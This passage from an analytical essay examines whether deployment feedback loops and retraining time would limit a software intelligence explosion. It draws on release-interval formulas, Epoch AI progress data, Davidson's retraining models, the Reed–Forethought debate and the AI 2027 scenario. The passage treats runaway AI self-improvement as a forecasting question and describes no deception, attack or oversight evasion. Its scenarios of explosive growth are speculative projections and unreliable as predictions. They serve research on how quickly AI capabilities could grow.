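For example, if a review costs $1.2 million and *h* is $1,000, the best interval is √2,400, or about 49 days. These amounts are invented, but because of the square root, whatever the amounts, a company has to make its reviews 49 times cheaper to justify an interval seven times shorter. Here, a review would have to cost about $24,500 for weekly releases and about $22 for releases every five hours. Only an almost fully automatic review, like Cursor's for Composer, could be that cheap.

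The interval also shortens when the delay cost rises, for instance because more people use the model or a rival may release first. OpenAI's median interval between release days fell from 51.5 days in 2024 to 37 in 2026. The formula would produce that fall if the ratio of review cost to delay cost halved, but many other changes could have produced it too, including the switch from occasional flagship releases to small updates.

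A company doesn't have to match the best interval exactly. Releasing twice or half as often as the formula recommends raises its cost only 25% above the minimum. Regulators could therefore add a moderate fixed cost to each release without changing the best interval much. Doubling *c* lengthens it by 41%.

The formula treats every update as equally risky, although a company may want to hold a large change for longer. It also optimises only the release interval, which is just one of the things that determine the loop time. In the 107-day loop, cutting the interval between training runs from a month to a day would save about two weeks, but the record would still spend 92 days in the other stages.

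### Observed progress as a ceiling

The formulas can produce almost any growth rate, so it helps to compare them with how fast models have improved. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Another of its analyses, which starts in April 2024, gives about 15. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the top score rose at a little over 16 points a year. At 14 to 16 points a year, the top score rises by about 2 points every 49 days.

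The recent growth rate may be higher. Epoch AI's undated page *GPT-5.1* gives that model a score of 151 and puts the best score of any model at 173. GPT-5.1 ranked first when it came out on 13 November 2025, so the record rose by 22 points in at most a little over a year. That would be roughly 3 points every 49 days. The scores have margins of error of several points, and a year is a short period, so this could be a real acceleration or partly noise.

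These figures include everything that makes models better. Deployment data have therefore added at most two or three points per seven weeks, if the other sources of progress did not make models worse on balance. Their contribution could be anywhere from zero to that maximum, or even negative if training on users' ratings damages skills that the index tests.

Before April 2024, the top score rose by about 8 points a year from all sources together. If deployment data contributed as many points a year then as it does now, the ceiling on its contribution falls to 8 of the current 15 or so points a year, or about one point every 49 days. That assumption may be wrong, because companies now have many more users and collect much richer records from coding agents.

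The timing of the acceleration also suggests that something else caused most of it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best explanation for the acceleration in those three was a separate, faster trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Reasoning models appeared when companies were also using more reinforcement learning and letting models do more computation per answer.

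The three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where software can check answers without users. The fourth, WeirdML V2, allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI found no acceleration on that measure, although it had little data from before reasoning models. If user feedback had driven the speed-up, one might expect it to extend beyond tasks that companies can score automatically. This evidence is indirect, since tests of mathematics and programming may not measure what models learn from users, such as tact or a team's conventions.

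We found no published estimate of the share of progress that comes from deployment data. Epoch AI divides progress between more training compute and better software, which it defines as reaching the same capability with less compute. Useful data from users would presumably count as software, along with new algorithms and purchased training tasks.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats data as a separate input to capability and lists how laboratories divide their research spending among people, data and computing as one of the biggest unknowns. Even knowing that split would not show how much data contributes to capability, because user data can cost far less than expert data and still teach a model more.

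Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI's contribution to AI research would make progress accelerate by itself if one extra point on Epoch's index raised research productivity by 15% or more. Their rough estimate of the actual increase is 9%. The equivalent figure for deployment would be how much one extra point improves the training value of the data that a model's users produce. A developer could begin to measure this by training copies of one model on equal amounts of user data from two released versions.

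Until someone publishes such a figure, the effect of a shorter loop on overall progress depends on two unknowns, the share *s* that comes from deployment and the exponent *a*. If models now gain 15 points a year and a company makes its loop *m* times shorter, the new pace is

15 × [(1 − *s*) + *s* × *m*^(1 − *a*)].

The table applies this to a loop that shrinks from 49 days to 7 days, so *m* = 7. All the entries are illustrations, and they assume that each point on the index represents the same proportional improvement and that the other sources of progress stay the same.

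| Share from deployment | *a* = 0 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 points a year | 17.5 | 15 |
| 25% | 37.5 points a year | 21.2 | 15 |
| 50% | 60 points a year | 27.3 | 15 |

The entries range from no change to a fourfold acceleration. The largest require both a high share and a gain per loop that stays the same with a seventh of the data. Many of the outcomes an agent would need to learn from also take longer than a week. A share of 10% with *a* = 0.5 would raise the pace by 2.5 points a year. That is smaller than the margin of error on many individual scores, so outsiders could easily miss it for a year or more.

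## Whether retraining time would hold back very rapid progress

If AI systems took over AI research, each better system could speed up the work on the next. Some researchers expect this to cause a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves faster and faster without more computers. One objection is that training each new system takes months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, examines this objection. The note concerns progress from automated research, not from users, but part of its reasoning also applies to the deployment loop.

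### Why five doublings become six

Davidson measures acceleration by how many times software must double before the pace of progress doubles. Software here means everything that improves AI apart from more computers. It doubles when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same machines. Ignoring retraining, Davidson roughly estimates five doublings, though it could be as few as two or more than ten.

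With retraining, each cycle consists of research to improve the software and then training a model with it. To double the pace, the company must halve the time for both. Five doublings of software halve the time for research. A sixth makes training twice as efficient, and the company uses this to train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time. The pace therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five.

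The effect on the whole process is small. If the first doubling takes a time *T* and the pace doubles every *N* doublings, each doubling takes 2^(−1/*N*) times as long as the one before. All the doublings together then take

*T* / (1 − 2^(−1/*N*)).

This is 7.7*T* for *N* = 5 and 9.2*T* for *N* = 6, a 19% increase, which agrees with Davidson's figure of about 20%. The extra doubling matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. For *N* = 1, it raises the total from 2*T* to 3.4*T*, or by 71%. The formula adds up infinitely many doublings, but real software would reach some limit first.

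Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) includes the extra doubling in a larger simulation. The chance of at least three years of normal progress within one year is 57% with retraining and 56% without it. For ten years of progress in one year, the chance is 19% with retraining and 17% without it.

Retraining can hardly make an explosion more likely, so part of this difference may be chance variation between simulations. But under the same rule, if progress slows, the company can let training take longer again and use the efficiency gains for better models, which softens the slowdown. Forethought puts the chance of such a slowdown, after an initial jump in speed, at about 40%.

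Progress accelerates in this simulation only if software doubles more than once each time total research effort doubles. Forethought's central estimate is 1.2 times. With its other central values, software must double about 20 times before the pace of progress doubles. Raising that number to 21 makes the process only 5% longer, so it's unsurprising that retraining barely changes the results.

### Why a spreadsheet gives a much longer delay

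Davidson also built a spreadsheet model, in which retraining matters far more. It starts when an AI that can do all AI research has just finished a 100-day training run. Algorithms are already doubling in efficiency every month, which Davidson puts at about ten times the pace of early 2025. In the version without retraining, every discovery immediately makes the AI more productive. In the version with retraining, the company uses half its computers to look for better algorithms and half to keep training the AI.

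The table gives the number of months until capability becomes infinite in the model, which Davidson treats as the end of the explosion.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | 30-day first run | 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | Not given | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the row for three doublings, the process takes about three times as long if the first training run takes 100 days. Under the theory, three doublings would become four, and the process would take only 30% longer.

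The length of the first run matters so much because new training has to add noticeably to the training the AI already has. In 60 days, half of the computers do as much training as all of them would in 30 days, which would add 30% to a 100-day run if efficiency stayed the same. In Davidson's spreadsheet, better algorithms raise that increase to 60%. After a 30-day first run, the same 60 days would double the total even without better algorithms.

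The theory avoids this slow start because it assumes that a company shortens its training runs over years as research speeds up. By the time research is ten times as fast, a run that used to take 100 days takes ten. The spreadsheet instead describes a company that automates research suddenly, so its research is ten times as fast but its training runs are still the old length.

A company that saw the change coming would have good reason to shorten its training runs. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every month, the formula for the best length of a run would give about 42 days, much closer to Davidson's 30-day case than to his 100-day case. But base runs have been getting longer, and if the trend continues they will take about seven months in late 2026. If research suddenly became ten times as fast while runs were still that long, the delay could be worse than any in the table.

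Some of Davidson's other assumptions also favour rapid progress. He assumes that a company can finish training much sooner by spreading it over enough computers, and warns that retraining could otherwise slow an explosion much more. Despite the note's title, the spreadsheet never trains a new model from scratch. It keeps training the same one, which would be harder if the company wanted to change the model's basic design. The theory is somewhat pessimistic in another respect, though, because it treats research and training as consecutive steps, while a company can work on new algorithms as it trains a model.

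Davidson concludes that an explosion would probably take more than ten months if training runs still lasted about three months at the start. He makes an exception for improvements that don't need a training run, such as better prompts, better use of tools and cheaper ways to run a model. Fine-tuning may also be an exception. This matters for deployment because most lessons from users can reach a model through notes or post-training, without a new base model.

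### A wait that better software cannot shorten

Davidson's argument depends on being able to shorten every step of the cycle. Some steps in the deployment loop can be shortened, since better software can speed up post-training and a better model can label records and write tests more quickly. But customers would not pay invoices twice as fast just because a model became twice as efficient. People also need time to review a new version, and Forethought's simulation assumes no pauses to help people understand new developments, ensure safety or assess legal risk.

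Suppose that a loop consists of a fixed wait *F*, for users, outcomes or review, and some work *W* that AI can speed up. The loop time is then

*L* = *F* + *W*.

Even if *W* falls to zero, the loop still takes *F* days. If no loop can improve capability by more than a factor of *G*, the most that capability can grow in a year is

*G*^(365/*F*).

Because *G* and *F* are constant, growth can speed up until the work takes almost no time, but after that it's at most exponential.

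The next table shows the difference for an invented case. The work takes 64 days in the first loop, and that time halves with each later loop.

| Loop | Days of work | Loop ends on day, with no wait | Loop ends on day, with a 30-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 94 |
| 2 | 32 | 96 | 156 |
| 3 | 16 | 112 | 202 |
| 4 | 8 | 120 | 240 |
| 5 | 4 | 124 | 274 |
| 6 | 2 | 126 | 306 |
| 7 | 1 | 127 | 337 |

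The company would complete infinitely many loops before day 128 if it didn't have to wait, but the wait limits it to seven loops in the first year and about twelve in each later year, however fast its AI becomes.

Growth could still be very fast. Twelve loops a year would multiply capability by more than 4,000 if each loop doubled it, or by about three if each loop added 10%. The fixed wait stops growth from accelerating, but the speed of growth depends as much on the gain per loop as on the length of the wait.

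That gain may not stay below a fixed limit. A better model could learn more from each record, or attract more users and collect more records. If the gain kept rising, growth could keep accelerating even if every loop took the same time. But only a limited number of loops would fit into a year, so capability could not become infinite by a certain date, although it does in Davidson's spreadsheet. Preparing several versions in parallel would not remove the wait, because a lesson that builds on an earlier one has to come after it.

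How long the wait is depends on what the model is learning. For example, an AI might quickly get much better at writing code that runs, but take longer to learn to write code that remains usable over time.

Models might also shorten the wait by judging their own work. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by Zvi in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks AI could learn on the job much as people do, partly by checking how its actions turned out. He thinks the two main weaknesses are that models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example. A model that overcame the first weakness could discover the wrong date order by running the program on old files, without waiting for a crash. It would still have to wait to find out whether customers bought a new product.

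### Practice in the world

Reed presents a broader version of the argument that some learning has to wait. He thinks AI becomes good at what it can practise, and that most practice requires slow, sequential contact with the real world. He therefore doubts that automating AI research would soon produce AI that is better than people at everything. Coding is an exception, because AI can practise it on AI companies' own work.

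By contrast, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that automated researchers will invent a much better learning method inside a data centre, and that companies will then use it to quickly teach AI the world's jobs.

Reed's first premise is that skills need practice. He points out that AI can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe. Forethought agrees that a trained model transfers poorly to new tasks, but argues that learning methods transfer well. AlphaZero, a method for learning games, mastered both chess and Go, even though a model trained on chess cannot play Go. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was originally made for text but also works for images, sound and robot control.

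This is a good reason to expect that a method invented for digital tasks could work elsewhere. The method would still require practice, just as AlphaZero had to play a great many games of Go. AlphaZero could play them quickly because a computer can play both sides and determine who won.

Reed also argues that AI companies lack the data for most kinds of practice. He writes that learning more from each example wouldn't help if there are no relevant examples. Forethought proposes collecting them. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, four months would yield more than 300 years of experience for each job. For a role that only one person holds, the AI would shadow that person like an apprentice, which would take longer.

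Such recordings would probably help AI catch up with people but would be less useful for surpassing them, because they show what people did, not what would have happened if the AI had acted differently. Reed doubts, for example, that an AI could design a superior military drone without advice from the front line and without seeing its first prototypes crash. A thousand teams could test prototypes at once, but each would have to wait for its own crash before making the next improvement.

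Reed also rejects simulation as a substitute. Researchers in a data centre can't tell whether an AI is improving at a task if they don't know what success looks like. Some information also doesn't exist until buyers, voters or rivals react. Reed compares this to Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours, where the strategy he has spent weeks planning is worthless after about five minutes of play.

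Forethought proposes developing a learning method on some digital tasks and then testing it on very different ones. For example, researchers could develop the method on code and mathematics, then test it on accounting software, a video game and old government computer systems. They would also include a few real-world tasks and keep improving the method until it transferred well.

If digital tasks are varied enough, this answers Reed's related claim that nobody could compare learning methods without a varied set of real problems. It does not answer his point about markets, because even a method that is excellent at learning from buyers' reactions could still have to wait for buyers to react.

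AI companies may be unable to get even existing data, because many companies depend on private knowledge for their advantage over competitors. Forethought thinks AI companies could pay very high prices for it, perhaps in their own shares, or train a separate model for each customer. Separate models would protect customers' secrets but slow learning, since lessons from one company would not reach the others. Reed suggests that AI companies could instead enter industries themselves and learn from their own factories or firms, though he notes that this too would be slow and expensive.

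Overall, Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. It also accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, and would slow the explosion once it began.

One reason is that today's models learned current AI methods from millions of articles and programs written by people. No such material would exist for a method that AI had just invented. Another is that companies can now improve their data by paying experts, but an AI that surpassed the experts would have to create better examples itself. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

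Forethought argues that these obstacles would not stop progress from accelerating, because they make every step harder by roughly the same proportion. If every step takes 50% longer, the steps still get shorter. But a fixed delay does not shrink as the steps do. A 50% delay extends a two-day loop to three days, while a 30-day wait extends it to 32. Forethought's reply therefore works for problems that better AI can solve faster. Reed's argument is strongest where the wait takes the same number of days however good the AI is.

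### Many copies that share their lessons

Dwarkesh Patel agrees with Reed that deployment will be important but is more optimistic about what it could achieve. In an earlier essay, he argues that learning on the job could cause an intelligence explosion even if algorithms stopped improving, because one model could work in every occupation at once and combine what all its copies learned, which people cannot do. In December 2025, he called this kind of learning the main driver of further progress after AGI, which he defines as AI that could fully automate 95% of office jobs.

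Patel credits a version of this idea to the researcher Beren Millidge. Agents would do different jobs, learn from them, and return their lessons to a shared model, which would learn from many agents in one batch. The agents could be specialists, each combining a common core of reasoning ability with the knowledge its job required.

Under this arrangement, an agent that learned on Monday that a company writes the day first in dates could use the lesson on Tuesday, but agents elsewhere would have to wait for the next merge and its review. The merge would therefore still be a deployment loop, with the same problems of conflicting lessons and forgetting.

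More agents would add lessons to each merge but would not make the results of their work arrive sooner. Patel also expects each additional agent to add less. The first 1,000 AI consultants might learn a lot, but the next 1,000 would learn less, and the millionth might see nothing that the others had missed. He wouldn't be surprised if the gains followed a power law. If the total number of useful lessons grew with the square root of the number of agents, going from 1,000 agents to a million would produce about 32 times as many lessons, and the average agent would contribute about 3% as much as before.

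Patel didn't expect continual learning to arrive all at once. He compared it to the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers are still improving. He expected companies to release early forms of continual learning in 2026, but thought that matching people at it could take another five to ten years.

For this reason, he doubts that one company would get far ahead of its rivals. They would study an early version, figure out how it worked and copy it. He also notes that earlier advantages people expected to reinforce themselves, such as having many chatbot users, did little to reduce competition.

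A rival that copied the leader's learning method would still lack the records the leader had trained on. Patel expects diminishing returns, which would make this less of a problem. Under the square-root rule, a company with four times as many agents would have only twice as many lessons. If returns diminished more slowly, or if the most valuable lessons were rare, the company with the most users could keep a much larger advantage.

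Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, expressed a similar view of learning in a November 2025 interview with Patel. He described the AI he has in mind as a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a very fast learner that does not yet know how to do most jobs. After its release, it would learn to be a programmer or a doctor through a period of trial and error. He expected AI that learns as well as people in five to 20 years.

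When Patel asked whether broad deployment would cause an intelligence explosion, Sutskever answered more cautiously. He thought very rapid economic growth was possible because companies would want to use such efficient workers. But he found it hard to predict how rapid the growth would be, since the world is large and parts of it move at different speeds.

Sutskever also expected companies to specialise. One might become the best at litigation and another at some complicated area of business, and rivals would not want to put in the computing and experience needed to catch up. Patel objected that the first company with such a learner could send a copy into every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said he had a strong intuition that things would turn out differently. His prediction rests on how markets usually develop rather than on any barrier that would stop one company from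 doing this.

### Daily updates in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes how an intelligence explosion might avoid long retraining. In January 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain begins to update the weights of its newest model, Agent-2, every day, using data that the previous day's version generated. By March, three data centres full of Agent-2 copies produce training data and two more update the weights. By June, research on algorithms runs at ten times its normal speed, and computing power has become the main limit. OpenBrain chooses to rely on almost continuous reinforcement learning rather than start new giant training runs.

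Retraining time hardly matters in this story because OpenBrain never pauses for months to train a model from scratch. But little of the daily training comes from customers. OpenBrain does not release Agent-2 to the public, and trains it on synthetic data, tasks such as games and coding problems, and recordings of paid workers. These sources avoid much of the wait for real outcomes.

In his reply to Patel's earlier essay, Kokotajlo gives real work a larger role. He imagines a company adding a round of training every week, and later every day, with more and more of the data coming from AI on the job. Such a company would have a release interval of one day, but its loop time would still be a month for any lesson whose outcome took a month to appear. The scenario partly accounts for this delay. Its models learn to choose promising research projects more slowly than they learn to code, because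 the feedback takes longer and there is less data.

Daily updates are plausible, since Cursor can already update Composer several times a day, but Agent-2 would have to improve at many more kinds of work than Composer does.

Kokotajlo and Patel also disagree about when AI will learn on the job as well as people. Patel gave even odds that it would happen by 2032, and Kokotajlo gave even odds that it would happen by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo expects AI that can do all coding to speed up research so much that ideas otherwise due in 2032 will arrive within the same year. Patel finds it implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could discover how to learn.

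According to Transformer, Davidson thinks AI will probably solve this problem quickly, because humans are proof that a solution exists. The human brain is good evidence that AI could learn from much less data, but it gives little indication of how long it would take to find a method.

### Observations that would favour each view

| View | Observation in its favour | Observation against it |
|---|---|---|
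| Retraining slows an explosion only slightly (Davidson's theory) | Developers shorten their training runs as research speeds up, and new models keep improving | Research becomes much faster but training runs still take months |
| Fixed waits stop learning from deployment from accelerating | Skills with instant scores improve faster and faster, while skills with slow outcomes improve at a steady rate | Skills with slow outcomes also accelerate, although the outcomes take as long as before |
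| Most skills need practice in the world (Reed) | Models improve in a field only after people start using them there | A model with no practice outside the data centre outperforms experts in negotiation or drone design |
| A better learning method overcomes the lack of data (Forethought) | A method developed on digital tasks learns an unfamiliar job with no more practice than a person needs | The method learns new software quickly but needs far more practice than people for other work |
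| Deployed copies bring gradual gains and no runaway leader (Patel) | Each additional group of copies teaches the model less, and rivals catch up within months | The company with the most copies moves steadily further ahead |
| Companies specialise (Sutskever) | Different companies lead in different occupations for years | One company's model leads in almost every occupation |
| Continual updates can replace new giant runs (*AI 2027*) | A general model with daily updates improves at a growing pace on the same base model | The gains shrink until the company trains a new base model |

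A developer could already test Patel's claim about diminishing returns by training copies of one model on the records of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 agents, then comparing how well each copy handled new work. If going from 10,000 to 100,000 agents helped about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, more deployment would still be valuable, although each gain of that size would need ten times as many agents.

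Reed's and Forethought's claims are harder to test against each other. If a model gets better at negotiation after companies start using it to negotiate, the improvement could come from a better base model released at the same time. A fair test would keep all records of one occupation out of training, then measure how much real practice each new model needed to learn it. A sharp fall in that amount from one model to the next would favour Forethought. But if the practice still took as many months because the result of each attempt was slow to arrive, Reed would be right about the delay, even though the AI was learning from far fewer examples.
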